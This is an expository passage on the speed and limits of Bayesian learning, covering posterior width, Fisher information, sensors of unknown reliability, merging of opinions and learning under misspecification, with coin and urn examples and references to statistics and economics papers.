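The rate at which a region of biases loses probability depends on how far the region is from the truth. If the coin is fair, a bias such as 0.501 remains plausible for a very long time, so the rate is little use for biases this close to the truth. The agent can instead measure the width of the interval of plausible biases. With a uniform prior and an even split of heads and tails, the standard deviation of the posterior is close to 0.5/√n after n tosses, or 0.016 after 1,000. About 95% of the posterior probability then lies between 0.469 and 0.531. Halving the width takes four times as many tosses, and one more decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many.

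The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives the general pattern. If a model with finitely many parameters is smooth, the data can identify the parameters, and the prior density is continuous and positive at the truth, then the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate. The prior has no effect on the limiting shape. For one parameter θ, the standard deviation is

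1/√(n I(θ))

where I(θ) is the *Fisher information*, a measure of how sharply the distribution of signals changes with the parameter. For a coin of bias p it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 for a fair coin. The proportion of heads itself varies around the true bias with the same standard deviation. This is why, in large samples, the agent's 95% interval contains the truth in about 95% of runs.

Fisher information is also the link between the width and the exponential rates. Consider D(p||q) as a function of q. It is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else, so its slope at p is zero, and the first term that matters nearby is the quadratic one. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes Fisher information as the second derivative of relative entropy at the true distribution, so for a small distance ε

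D(p||p + ε) ≈ ½ I(p) ε²

For a fair coin this is 2ε²:

| Rival bias | Relative entropy from 0.5 | 2ε² | Tosses for odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 2.3 million |
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 23,000 |
| 0.55 | 0.00503 | 0.005 | 920 |
| 0.6 | 0.0204 | 0.02 | 230 |
| 0.7 | 0.087 | 0.08 | 53 |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 0.32 | 9 |

After n tosses, the evidence against a bias at distance ε from the truth is about 2nε² nats. This reaches about one nat when ε is of order 1/√n, so closer biases remain nearly as plausible as the truth. Under the quadratic approximation, the posterior density is proportional to e^(−½nIε²), where I is the Fisher information. This is the bell curve of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

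Further out, the bell curve becomes unreliable. It gives an exponent of 0.0200 instead of 0.0204 for biases above 0.6, but 0.32 instead of 0.511 for biases above 0.9. This is consistent with the theorem, which only guarantees that the *difference* between the two probabilities of a region goes to zero, and both are already tiny.

*A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sizes of deviation for a sample mean, and the same distinction applies to the posterior here. As n grows, the posterior probability beyond a fixed number of standard deviations from the centre stays roughly constant. Beyond a fixed distance, it falls exponentially. Between these two scales, beyond a distance proportional to √(ln n/n), it falls like a power of n.

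### Is the coin exactly fair?

The lack of a closest rival slows learning even if the agent singles out the truth in advance. Suppose the agent gives probability ½ to the coin being exactly fair and spreads the other ½ uniformly over all biases. If the coin is fair and n tosses split evenly between heads and tails, the odds on fairness are about √(2n/π), or 25 to 1 after 1,000 tosses. Reaching 1,000 to 1 takes about 1.6 million tosses. An agent who only had to tell the fair coin from the 0.6 coin would need about 340.

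If the coin is not fair, learning is fast again. With a true bias of 0.6, the odds against fairness grow exponentially at the rate D(0.6||0.5), or 0.0201 per toss, and after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses they are about 20 million to 1. When the coin is fair, the odds in favor of exact fairness grow only in proportion to √n, because biases very close to 0.5 fit the tosses almost as well as 0.5 does.

This slow growth leads to a disagreement with classical statistics called the *Lindley paradox*. Suppose 1,000 tosses give 532 heads. A standard test rejects fairness at the 5% level, but this agent's odds are 3.3 to 1 in favour of a fair coin. Datta and colleagues give a similar case with normally distributed signals, in which a result just significant at the 5% level after 1,000 observations favours the null hypothesis by 5.8 to 1. They trace the conflict to the classical cut-off, which stays at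 1.96 standard errors for every sample size, while the Bayesian one grows roughly as √(ln n).

The weight this deserves depends on the prior for an unfair coin. The uniform prior puts most of its probability on biases far from 0.5, which 532 heads make very implausible. If the agent spread the half of the prior assigned to an unfair coin evenly over biases from 0.4 to 0.6, the odds of fairness would be one-fifth as high, and 532 heads would count slightly against fairness. The √n growth would be the same under either prior.

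### What ignorance costs in predictions

An agent may care more about predicting the next toss than about identifying its coin. Suppose it states a probability for each outcome before the toss, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. Its *excess loss* is its loss minus the loss of someone who knows the coin's bias.

Multiplied together, the agent's successive predictions give the overall probability it assigned to the whole sequence. Bayes' rule then gives an exact formula for finitely many states:

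total excess loss = ln (posterior probability of the truth / prior probability of the truth)

The posterior can't exceed 1, so the total is at most the logarithm of one over the prior. With three equally probable coins, that limit is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, however many tosses the agent predicts. If the coin is fair and the first 100 tosses split evenly, the agent has already lost 0.98 nats.

With a coin of unknown bias, the total has no limit, but it grows very slowly. After n tosses, the agent's estimate of the bias has a variance of about 1/(nI). By the quadratic approximation, the expected excess loss on the next toss is about

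½ I × 1/(nI) = 1/(2n)

The Fisher information cancels, so this holds for any bias strictly between 0 and 1. Adding up 1/(2n) over the tosses gives roughly ½ ln n. Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, proved more generally that for a model with d parameters, the expected total is (d/2) ln n plus a constant. A die with unknown face probabilities has five free parameters, because the six probabilities must add up to 1. Each tenfold increase in the number of throws therefore adds about 5.8 nats to the expected total.

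Datta and colleagues give the constant. For one parameter, with π₀ as the prior density at the truth, the expected total is approximately

½ ln(n/(2πe)) + ½ ln I − ln π₀

For a fair coin and a uniform prior, this comes to 2.73 nats after 1,000 tosses and 6.2 after a million. In data compression, excess loss is extra code length, so a code that estimates the bias as it goes uses about four more bits to encode 1,000 tosses than one designed for a fair coin.

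The finite bound explains the logarithm. After n tosses, the agent can't tell apart biases that are within about 1/√n of each other, so it is in much the same position as an agent with about √n separate coins. Each has a prior probability of about 1/√n, and the logarithm of the reciprocal is about ½ ln n. For 1,000 tosses, a loss of 2.73 nats corresponds to a prior probability of 0.065, which the uniform prior assigns to an interval about four posterior standard deviations wide.

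*Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) gives a comparable result for signals that depend on one another and whose distribution changes over time.

A low total loss also keeps the predictions close to the truth. *Entropy bounds on Bayesian learning* (Gossner and Tomala, 2008) bounds the average distance between the agent's predictions and the true probabilities by a function of this total, the cumulative relative entropy. A simple bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, by which two coins' probabilities of heads differ by at most √(D/2). The expected gap, averaged over n tosses, is therefore at most √(total loss / 2n). For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin with a uniform prior, the bound is 3.7 percentage points and the actual average is about 2.4. With three equally probable coins, the bound is 2.3 points.

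## A sensor of unknown reliability: when signals cannot identify the state

The learning rate shrinks towards zero as we add coins with biases closer and closer to the true coin's. It is exactly zero when another state gives the same distribution of signals as the true state. Suppose an agent has one of three coins. The brass coin and the steel coin both land heads with probability 0.6, and the copper coin is fair. The agent hears the results of the tosses but never sees or touches the coin.

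Heads is as probable from brass as from steel, and so is tails, so every toss has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the relative entropy between the two toss distributions is zero. An agent who starts out thinking brass twice as probable as steel will still have odds of 2 to 1 after ten million tosses. The odds don't fluctuate, because each toss changes the log odds by exactly zero, not just by zero on average.

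The agent does learn whether the coin is copper. If it is brass, each toss adds an average of 0.020 nats to the log odds of brass against copper, and the same amount to the log odds of steel against copper. The probability of copper falls exponentially, and the agent ends up assigning probability 2/3 to brass and 1/3 to steel.

*Identification* is the condition that different states give different signal distributions. Where it fails, the states fall into groups that share a distribution. Cripps (2024), in *Common Identification and Common Learning*, calls this grouping the agent's "identification partition". Once the observed frequencies are close enough to the true ones, Cripps shows, the probability of the group that contains the truth after n signals is at least

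1 − e^(−bn)/(prior probability of the truth)

where b is a positive constant. Within the group, the relative probabilities never change. The agent can work out the groups before the first signal, so it knows in advance which questions the data will leave open.

### Adding a source that separates the group

A working magnet would distinguish brass from steel at once. A faulty magnet that responds to steel 60% of the time and to brass 40% of the time would take longer, because it provides only 0.081 nats per test, the same rate as the urns. The agent has to keep testing with the magnet, since a single response multiplies the odds on steel by only 1.5 and tossing the coin doesn't change them further.

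Two sources can identify all the states even if neither does so alone. In an example from Cripps, there are four states and two sources, each of which shows a 0 or a 1:

| State | Probability of 0 from source 1 | Probability of 0 from source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 3/5 |

Source 1 can't separate states 1 and 2, and source 2 can't separate states 1 and 3. Cripps gives each source to a different person and asks what the two can come to know in common, which is less than either knows alone. A single agent who sees both sources learns the state, because every pair of states differs on at least one source.

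The agent learns even faster by recording signals from the two sources as pairs. If state 1 is true, source 2 alone provides 0.059 nats of evidence against state 2 per signal. Each pair provides 0.077 nats, because the sources in Cripps's example are correlated in a way that also depends on the state.

Correlation alone can be enough to identify the state. Suppose two sources each show 0 half the time, whichever of two states is true, but they agree three-quarters of the time in the first state and half the time in the second. An agent who tallied each source separately would learn nothing about the state, but one who compared the two signals in each pair would gain 0.131 nats per pair on average if the first state were true.

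### A sensor with doubtful wiring

Identification can also fail because the agent is unsure how the signals work. For example, a sensor might report which of two states, A or B, is true. Each report is right with probability 0.7 if the sensor is wired correctly, and 0.3 if it is wired in reverse. The agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it is wired in reverse, and considers A and B equally probable whichever way the sensor is wired.

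The agent is now uncertain about two things, so there are four possibilities:

| State and wiring | Prior probability | Chance of an "A" report |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| B, reversed | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| B, correct | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| A, reversed | 0.05 | 0.3 |

If 70% of the reports are "A" in the long run, the agent becomes certain that one of the first two rows is true. The evidence against the other two grows at D(0.7||0.3), or 0.339 nats per report. Every report has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the first two rows, so the odds on A settle at 0.45 to 0.05, or 9 to 1.

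They get there quickly. As with the urns, only the lead matters, and with a long-run frequency of 0.7 the lead of the "A" reports grows by four for every ten reports:

| Lead of "A" reports | Odds on A, wiring certainly correct | Odds on A, 10% chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 30 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 880 | 8.9 |
| 16 | 770,000 | 9.0 |

After about 20 reports, the agent has learned nearly everything it can from the sensor. The chance of a wrong decision levels off at 10%, so the error exponent is zero.

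The prior odds between A and B now have a permanent effect, unlike when the signals identify the state. If the agent gives A a prior probability of 0.2, the same reports lead to odds of 0.25 × 9, or 2.25 to 1, in favour of A, and its probability that the wiring is reversed rises from 0.1 to 0.31. If the prior probability of A is only 0.05, the final probabilities are 0.32 for A and 0.68 for a reversed sensor. An agent can therefore receive the report "A" 70% of the time in an endless series and reasonably conclude that B is more probable.

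Testing the sensor on a case where A is known to be true gives evidence about the wiring, on average 0.339 nats per report. If seven out of ten test reports are "A", the odds on correct wiring rise from 9:1 to about 270:1, and the limiting odds on A rise to the same value. Any finite number of tests raises this limit but leaves it finite.

More sensors also help, if their wirings are independent. Reading one sensor forever gives the agent as much information as a single signal that is right nine times in ten, or 1.76 nats on average. If two sensors both report "A" 70% of the time, the limiting odds are 81 to 1. If one favours A and the other B, they cancel out. Learning is again exponential, but in the number of sensors, not the number of reports. If a wiring mistake in one sensor would be repeated in all of them, the extra sensors add nothing.

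### Reliability on a continuous scale

Usually an agent's doubts about a source aren't limited to two possibilities. Suppose that in each state the long-run frequency of "A" reports could be anything from 0 to 1, with density f_A in state A and f_B in state B. If the observed frequency tends to r, then

limiting odds on A = prior odds on A × f_A(r)/f_B(r)

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proves this for any finite number of states and signal values, provided the densities are continuous, finite and positive everywhere. With k "A" reports out of n, the probability of the data in state A is the integral of pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ f_A(p) over all p. As n grows, the factor pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ forms an ever sharper spike around k/n, so the integral depends on f_A only through its height there. The spike is the same in state B and cancels from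 the ratio.

So the agent might as well have received a single signal, the number r. A million reports help the agent estimate r precisely, but once it knows r, further reports add no evidence about the state.

A simulation in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* shows the log-likelihood ratio levelling off. The lecture compares two people's priors for the bias of one coin, but the arithmetic also fits a single agent who wonders which of two mints made the coin. The bias p is the probability of heads. It has density 8(1 − p)⁷ for coins from the first mint, which mostly land tails, and 8p⁷ for coins from the second, which mostly land heads. If the coin's bias is 0.65, the likelihood ratio in favour of the second mint tends to (0.65/0.35)⁷, or about 76, so the agent needs another coin to learn more about the mint. In the simulated run, the ratio was about 59 after 600 tosses.

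Uncertainty about reliability doesn't always prevent learning. Suppose the agent knows that the sensor is right between 60% and 90% of the time. A long-run frequency of 0.7 for "A" reports is then impossible in state B, where the frequency must be between 0.1 and 0.4. The closest possible value is 0.4, so the odds on A grow exponentially at the rate D(0.7||0.4), or 0.184 nats per report. This is slower than for a sensor known to be right 70% of the time, but the odds still grow without limit.

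Acemoglu and colleagues use the term *full identification* for this situation, in which each long-run frequency is possible in at most one state. The opposite assumption, *full support*, is that every frequency, however improbable, is possible in every state. Under full support, the ratio f_A(r)/f_B(r) is always finite and positive, so the agent never becomes certain.

One reason to prefer full support to full identification is how the agent responds to surprising data. Suppose an agent is certain that the sensor is right exactly 70% of the time, and 90% of the reports are "A". The agent becomes increasingly sure of A but keeps predicting that 70% of future reports will be "A", attributing the excess to chance however long it lasts. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) describes this as dogmatism about how the signals arise. With full support, the agent's predictions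 converge to the observed frequency, whatever it is.

### Doubt that shrinks to nothing

Full support rules out complete certainty, but an agent with only a tiny doubt about the sensor expects to end up with only a tiny doubt about the state. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that as the densities concentrate on a single frequency for each state, and the frequencies differ, the probability the agent assigns to ending up nearly certain of the truth approaches 1.

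The agent may be wrong about which frequencies to expect. In the paper's main example, the sensor's accuracy lies in a narrow window of width λ with high probability, 1 − ε, and could be anything from 0 to 1 with small probability ε. If ε and λ are both 0.01 and the long-run frequency falls inside the window for state A, the limiting likelihood ratio for A is about 9,900. Outside both this window and the matching one for state B, the density is ε under either state, so the ratio is 1. The agent then concludes that the sensor is uninformative and returns to its prior.

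Now compare an agent whose window is centred on 70% with one whose window is centred on 72%. Both start at even odds, and exactly 70% of the reports are "A":

| Reports | Odds on A, expecting 70% | Odds on A, expecting 72% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 38 |
| 100 | 870 | 790 |
| 1,000 | 2,700 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 7,200 | 5.6 |
| 20,000 | 8,700 | 1.01 |
| Limit | 9,900 | 1 |

After 1,000 reports, both agents are at least 99.9% sure of A. After 20,000, the agent who expected 72% has returned to its prior probability for A. A share of 70% could easily be a chance deviation from 72% in 1,000 reports, but not plausibly in 20,000. The agent therefore concludes that the sensor isn't the one it expected, and it doesn't know whether the reports from any other sensor are evidence for A or against it.

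Acemoglu and colleagues are mainly interested in agreement between people. Economists usually assume that everyone starts from the same prior, and often defend this with Savage's result that informative evidence leads people to the truth whatever their priors. In the example, each person is almost certain that they will learn the state and that the other will not, because each expects the frequency to fall in their own window and outside the other's. If their priors for A are 1/3 and 2/3, then for small ε and λ their beliefs end up at least about 1/3 apart, whatever the long-run frequency.

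The general theorem starts from any model in which both people know exactly how the signals depend on the state, even if they agree about it. One can always add a vanishingly small amount of uncertainty to such a model in a way that makes both people nearly certain of a lasting disagreement of at least some fixed size. Not every small doubt has this effect. For instance, two people who share the same densities and prior will always agree.

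### Thick tails and thin tails

The windows are artificial, because the density drops abruptly at their edges. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider smooth bell-shaped densities that become ever narrower. The outcome then depends on how quickly the density falls in its tails, far from the centre.

Suppose an agent expects 75% "A" reports in state A and 25% in state B, and the actual frequency is 70%. That is 5 percentage points from what the agent expects in state A and 45 from what it expects in state B. The limiting odds on A, from even prior odds, are the density at a distance of 0.05 divided by the density at 0.45. The table compares a normal density with a Cauchy density, which eventually falls only as the inverse square of the distance:

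| Spread of the density | Limiting odds, normal | Limiting odds, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 41 |
| 0.02 | 4 × 10¹⁰⁸ | 70 |
| Approaching zero | infinite | 81 |

(The spread is the standard deviation for the normal density and the scale parameter for the Cauchy, which has no standard deviation.)

With thin tails, such as those of the normal distribution, both distances become very improbable as the spread shrinks, but 0.45 becomes improbable so much faster that the agent becomes practically certain. With thick tails, which fall as a power of the distance, the ratio approaches (0.45/0.05)², or 81, so the agent's remaining doubt settles at about 1.2%, however small its initial uncertainty about the sensor.

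As the uncertainty vanishes, two people with different central estimates therefore come to agree if the tails are thin, but continue to disagree if the tails are thick. This result assumes that the likelihood ratio converges uniformly near the frequencies they expect, an assumption that excludes the narrow windows.

The disagreement can be small, though. If one person expects 70% and the other 75%, and both have Cauchy densities, the eventual gap at a frequency of 70% is only about 1.2 percentage points. If they expect 60% and 75%, the gap at a frequency of 60% is about 16 points. Acemoglu and colleagues note that in this smooth case the disagreement disappears as the central estimates get closer. So a substantial disagreement requires either substantially different expectations or densities that change as abruptly as the windows.

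Thick tails are a natural assumption for someone who isn't sure how uncertain to be. For example, a normal distribution with an unknown variance leads to a t-distribution, which has thick tails. The observer then has to learn from the data both how the sensor works and which state is true.

### Agreement in the medium run

Both agents in the table of reports were confident of A for thousands of reports before their beliefs separated. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this happens generally. Suppose two people would eventually agree in the model without uncertainty. Then for any small gap and any number of signals, if the uncertainty is small enough, there is a period of that many consecutive signals during which their beliefs are unlikely to differ by more than that gap. Their different priors keep them apart before that period, and the fine details of their densities may separate them again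 afterward.

How long this agreement lasts depends partly on how hard it is to detect the difference between the expected and actual frequencies. In a numerical version of the window example with ε and λ both about 0.001, Acemoglu and colleagues find that expected disagreement starts to grow rapidly after only about 30 signals. For the sensors expected to be right 70% and 72% of the time, the difference is so small that separation takes thousands of reports. The limit matters little in practice to an agent who will see a few hundred reports from such a sensor.

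### Don't people know which way a signal points?

One objection is that, in practice, uncertainty about evidence is rarely this extreme. People may not know how reliable a source is, but they usually know which state its reports favour. In that case, more "A" reports should never make A less probable. For example, extra publications in a good journal should help a candidate for promotion, and finding nuclear residues at more sites should never reduce the suspicion that a country has a secret weapons programme.

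Acemoglu and colleagues reply that these intuitions fail when the numbers are large enough. In their example, a university president from another field has to decide on a promotion. The head of the candidate's department says that one journal publishes only exceptional work, and the candidate has three papers in it. Five would be even more impressive, but 200 or 2,000 would make the president start to doubt what the department head said about the journal. Similarly, residues at three sites might be close to proof of a weapons programme, while residues everywhere in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty or were reacting to something in the local geography.

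These examples are convincing for extreme frequencies, and a good reason not to give such frequencies a probability of zero. They give less support to the window example, in which an agent treats 72% as almost conclusive and 70% as worthless. Hardly anyone would stop trusting a sensor over a difference of two percentage points. The result on thick tails is more plausible in this respect, because the strength of the evidence changes gradually with the frequency.

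Acemoglu and colleagues also show that lasting disagreement is possible even when more "A" reports never count against A. The effect is weaker because each person expects disagreement in only one of the two states.

### Agreeing about the signals but not the state

The agent with the doubtful sensor never learns whether A is true, but it does learn to predict the reports. Once it has ruled out two of the four possibilities, the remaining two both imply that 70% of future reports will be "A". A second agent that puts the chance of reversed wiring at 40% ends up with odds of 1.5 to 1 on A, compared with 9 to 1 for the first, but the two agents make the same predictions about every future report.

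This is an instance of a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Suppose two people see the same signals and agree on which events have probability zero. Then each is certain, with probability 1, that their predictions will *merge*, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event tends to zero. This includes events that depend on infinitely many signals, such as whether the long-run frequency of heads will be above one half.

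QuantEcon's proof uses the ratio of the probabilities that two people assign to all the signals so far. Each new signal multiplies this ratio by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that signal after seeing the earlier ones. Under the theorem's condition, the overall ratio converges to a finite positive number, so these factors must approach 1. A longer version of the argument extends this to predictions about the whole future.

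*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. For example, if one person is certain that a coin's bias is 0.30 and another is certain that it is 0.75, their opinions will never come closer, because neither allows for the sequences that the other expects.

Merging can be slow. For the two coin priors in QuantEcon's lecture, the largest difference between the two people's predictions starts at 0.99. In the simulated run with a bias of 0.65, it was still 0.23 after 600 tosses, and it falls roughly as 5.85/√n, where n is the number of tosses. After 600 tosses, their probabilities of heads on the next toss differ by much less than 0.23. They disagree most about events involving the long-run frequency of heads, because those predictions depend on exactly where each person thinks the bias lies.

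Philosophers use merging theorems to answer the complaint that Bayesian probabilities are too subjective. *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* (Stewart and Nielsen, 2018) summarises the answer as the claim that initial differences matter only temporarily, as long as the priors are similar enough and people see the same growing body of evidence. This is right for predictions of the signals, but for beliefs about the state, the signals must also identify the state. Liang points out that the two people in the window example satisfy the Blackwell–Dubins condition, so their predictions merge, but their beliefs about the state need not, because a perfectly accurate sensor in state A and a perfectly inaccurate one in state B would both report "A" every time.

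An agent may not need to identify the state. A gambler who bets on the next report needs only the frequency of each report. Acemoglu and colleagues give a contrasting example: economists evaluating a policy need to know what the policy will do, not how often other researchers will publish a given estimate of the effects of similar policies.

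## A coin that no hypothesis describes: learning with the truth left out

An agent tosses a fair coin but thinks its bias must be either 0.4 or 0.7, each with probability ½. This is *misspecification*, which means that the agent's prior gives no probability to the distribution that generates the signals or to distributions sufficiently close to it. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, so the agent will never learn that the coin is fair.

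It will become certain of something else. A tail is twice as probable with a bias of 0.4 as with 0.7, so each tail doubles the odds on 0.4. Each head multiplies them by 4/7. One head and one tail together multiply the odds by 8/7, and a fair coin produces about as many heads as tails, so the odds on 0.4 grow exponentially:

| Tosses | Odds on 0.4 after an even split | Runs in which 0.7 is ahead |
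|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 to 1 | 38% |
| 100 | 790 to 1 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 10²⁹ to 1 | 0.04% |

### Why belief goes to the closest hypothesis

Let P be the true distribution, and let A and B be the two that the agent allows. The log-likelihood ratio of A over B can be split into two parts:

ln (A(x)/B(x)) = ln (P(x)/B(x)) − ln (P(x)/A(x))

When the signals come from P, the average of the right-hand side is D(P||B) − D(P||A). By the strong law of large numbers, the log odds on A grow at this rate on almost every sequence. For the coin, D(0.5||0.7) is 0.087 and D(0.5||0.4) is 0.020, so the log odds on 0.4 grow by an average of 0.067 per toss. If A is the truth, D(P||A) is zero and the rate is the usual D(A||B).

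The lecture slides *Consistency of Bayesian Learning* use the same argument for any finite set of hypotheses. An older paper, Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966), showed the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. Berk called this set the "asymptotic carrier".

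The "closest" hypothesis here can differ from the one whose bias is numerically nearest the truth. If a coin's true bias is 0.9 and the agent allows only 0.7 and 0.99, belief goes to 0.7, which has the smaller relative entropy. In a more extreme case, the true bias is 0.999 and the agent allows only 1 and 0.5. The odds on 1 double with every head, and the first tail takes 1,000 tosses to arrive on average. That tail rules out a bias of 1 and leaves the agent permanently certain that the coin is fair.

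### Certainty without a warning

After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the agent who considers only the biases 0.4 and 0.7 possible is practically certain of 0.4. Yet a coin with that bias would produce 500 or more heads only about once in ten billion runs of 1,000 tosses. The posterior doesn't reflect this, because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, and 0.7 fits the tosses far worse.

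The error costs the agent money if it bets. The agent values a ticket that pays $1 on heads at 40 cents, so it will sell one for 45 cents before each toss and lose an average of 5 cents per toss for as long as it plays. Its excess loss in predicting the tosses also grows without limit, by 0.020 nats per toss. If the agent had a finite number of hypotheses that included the truth, the total excess loss would be bounded.

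Beforehand, this agent would have been as sure as Savage's that enough tosses would reveal the bias.

Some of the earlier guarantees also fail. Turing's result that the average factor in favour of a false hypothesis is 1 holds only if the hypothesis it is compared with is true. Here, each toss multiplies the odds on 0.7 by 7/4 or 1/2, and the average factor is 1.125. The odds on 0.7 still shrink on almost every sequence, but Doob's inequality no longer limits how often they become large first. In a correct model, an agent who starts at even odds has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the wrong hypothesis. This agent has between a 17% and 21% chance of becoming 99% sure of 0.7 before it settles on 0.4.

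The chance that 0.7 is ahead after n tosses falls exponentially at a rate of only 0.0057, less than a tenth of the rate at which the log odds grow. In a correct model with two similar hypotheses, the first rate would be about a quarter of the second. The fraction is smaller here because the variance of the evidence is nearly six times its mean, instead of about twice.

### Two hypotheses equally far from the truth

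Now suppose the agent considers only 0.4 and 0.6 as possible probabilities of heads. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, as with the urns. But the coin is fair, so the log odds follow a symmetric random walk with steps of 0.405.

One might expect the agent to remain undecided. Instead, it is nearly always close to certain:

| Tosses | Chance that the posterior is between 1% and 99% |
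|---|---|
| 100 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

After an even number of tosses, the agent is less than 99% sure only if the numbers of heads and tails differ by at most ten, but the typical lead grows in proportion to √n. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of one standard deviation is 100, which gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

This confidence never lasts. A symmetric random walk returns to zero infinitely often with probability 1, so the agent becomes practically certain of 0.6, later practically certain of 0.4, and so on forever. But the average wait for a return is infinite, and the hypothesis ahead at toss 10,000 has about an even chance of staying ahead through toss 20,000. An observer who looked in during that time could easily conclude that the agent had finished learning.

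Berk's 1966 paper includes an example in which the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses but doesn't converge in any sense within it. *Consistency of Bayesian Learning* illustrates this with a fair coin and an agent that considers only biases of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/10. The agent rules out 1/10 exponentially fast, but its belief keeps swinging between the other two, coming arbitrarily close to certainty of each. If the agent has to act on its beliefs, its behaviour can settle only if some action is best under both.

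The slides also give a condition under which there is only one closest hypothesis: the true distribution gives every signal positive probability, and the agent's set of hypotheses contains all mixtures of its members. For example, an agent who allows every bias from 0.6 to 0.9 will settle on 0.6. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point even if the model is wrong.

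Exact ties are rare, but a near tie behaves much like an exact one for a long time. In an example from Liang, a signal has a true probability of 2/3, and the agent considers only 4/5 and 1/2. The relative entropies from the truth to these hypotheses are 0.049 and 0.057, so belief converges to 4/5. However, the log odds in favour of 4/5 grow by only 0.008 per signal on average, with a standard deviation of 0.65 per signal. After 1,000 signals, the agent still favours 1/2 in about 35% of runs. It takes about 27,000 signals for the average log odds to reach twice their standard deviation.

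### A rate for every sequence

Berk's theorem doesn't give a speed. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2023), in *Pathwise concentration bounds for Bayesian beliefs*, supply one that holds for every possible sequence of signals, rather than almost every sequence from a fixed distribution. It compares the hypotheses with f, the frequencies the agent has actually observed. For any small ε and any α below 1, after n signals,

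posterior odds on the hypotheses within ε of the best fit ≥ A × e^(αεn)

A hypothesis q is within ε of the best fit if D(f||q) exceeds its minimum over the agent's set by at most ε. The constant A depends on ε, α and the prior, but not on the sequence. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible signals and that the prior doesn't become arbitrarily thin around any hypothesis it allows. The second assumption always holds if there are finitely many hypotheses.

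The finite case has a short proof that does not require the signals to be random. The probability of the data under q is e^(−nD(f||q)) times a factor that is the same for every hypothesis. If q fits worse than the best hypothesis by more than ε, its posterior odds relative to the best one are therefore less than its prior odds times e^(−nε). Summing these odds shows that the total posterior probability of all such hypotheses is less than e^(−nε) divided by the prior probability of the best one.

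An earlier theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman gave a similar guarantee, but only for priors that cover every possible distribution. It therefore doesn't apply to misspecified agents or to anyone with a finite list of hypotheses.

Fudenberg and colleagues show why the guarantee has to cover near-best hypotheses as well as the best one. Suppose the agent starts with even odds on two biases toward heads, 1/4 and 3/4, and the coin alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. After every odd toss, heads are one ahead and 3/4 fits best, but the odds on it are only 3 to 1, no matter how long the sequence is. The difference in fit is ln 3 divided by the number of tosses, so the two hypotheses eventually come within any ε of each other.

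When the signals are i.i.d., the observed frequencies are usually close to the true ones, and Sanov's theorem bounds the probability that they aren't. Fudenberg and colleagues combine these two results to give a rate for Berk's theorem. For some positive K, the agent's belief in hypotheses away from the closest ones is below e^(−Kn), except with a probability that falls at least as fast as e^(−Kn). For the agent who allows 0.4 and 0.7, the largest possible K is about 0.005. Belief in 0.7 typically falls at a rate of 0.067, but the probability of a misleadingly high share of heads falls much more slowly, and the same K has to work for both.

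### A wrong model can give the right answer

Misspecification does no harm if the closest hypothesis is right about what the agent wants to know. Suppose an agent measures a length repeatedly and assumes that the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, when they actually follow some other distribution with a mean of zero. The relative entropy from the true distribution to a normal distribution with mean m is a constant plus half the average squared distance of the measurements from m. That average is smallest when m is the true length, so the agent's belief concentrates there.

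Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extend this to regression, where the agent estimates a whole curve. Under suitable conditions, an agent who wrongly assumes normal errors still learns the right curve. Their general theorem gives the speed at which the posterior closes in on the closest distribution when a model has infinitely many parameters. The speed depends on how much prior probability lies near that distribution and on the model's complexity, measured by how many sets of a certain kind it takes to cover the model.

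The agent's confidence can still be wrong when its estimate is right. If the errors in the length example really have a standard deviation of 2, the agent's 95% intervals are half as wide as they should be and contain the true length only about 67% of the time.

### Counting every draw twice

Someone draws balls from the red urn, which is 60% red, and two people report each colour to the agent. The agent takes the two reports for independent draws, an error that economists call correlation neglect. In fact, the second report always repeats the first:

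| Pair of reports | Actual probability | Agent's probability if the urn is red | Agent's probability if the urn is green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both red | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Both green | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| One of each | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Both hypotheses are far from the truth. The relative entropy from the truth is 0.673 to the agent's version of the red urn and 0.835 to its version of the green one. Belief depends only on the difference, which is 0.162 in favour of red, exactly twice the correct learning rate. Doubling the log odds doesn't change their sign, so the agent still converges on the correct urn.

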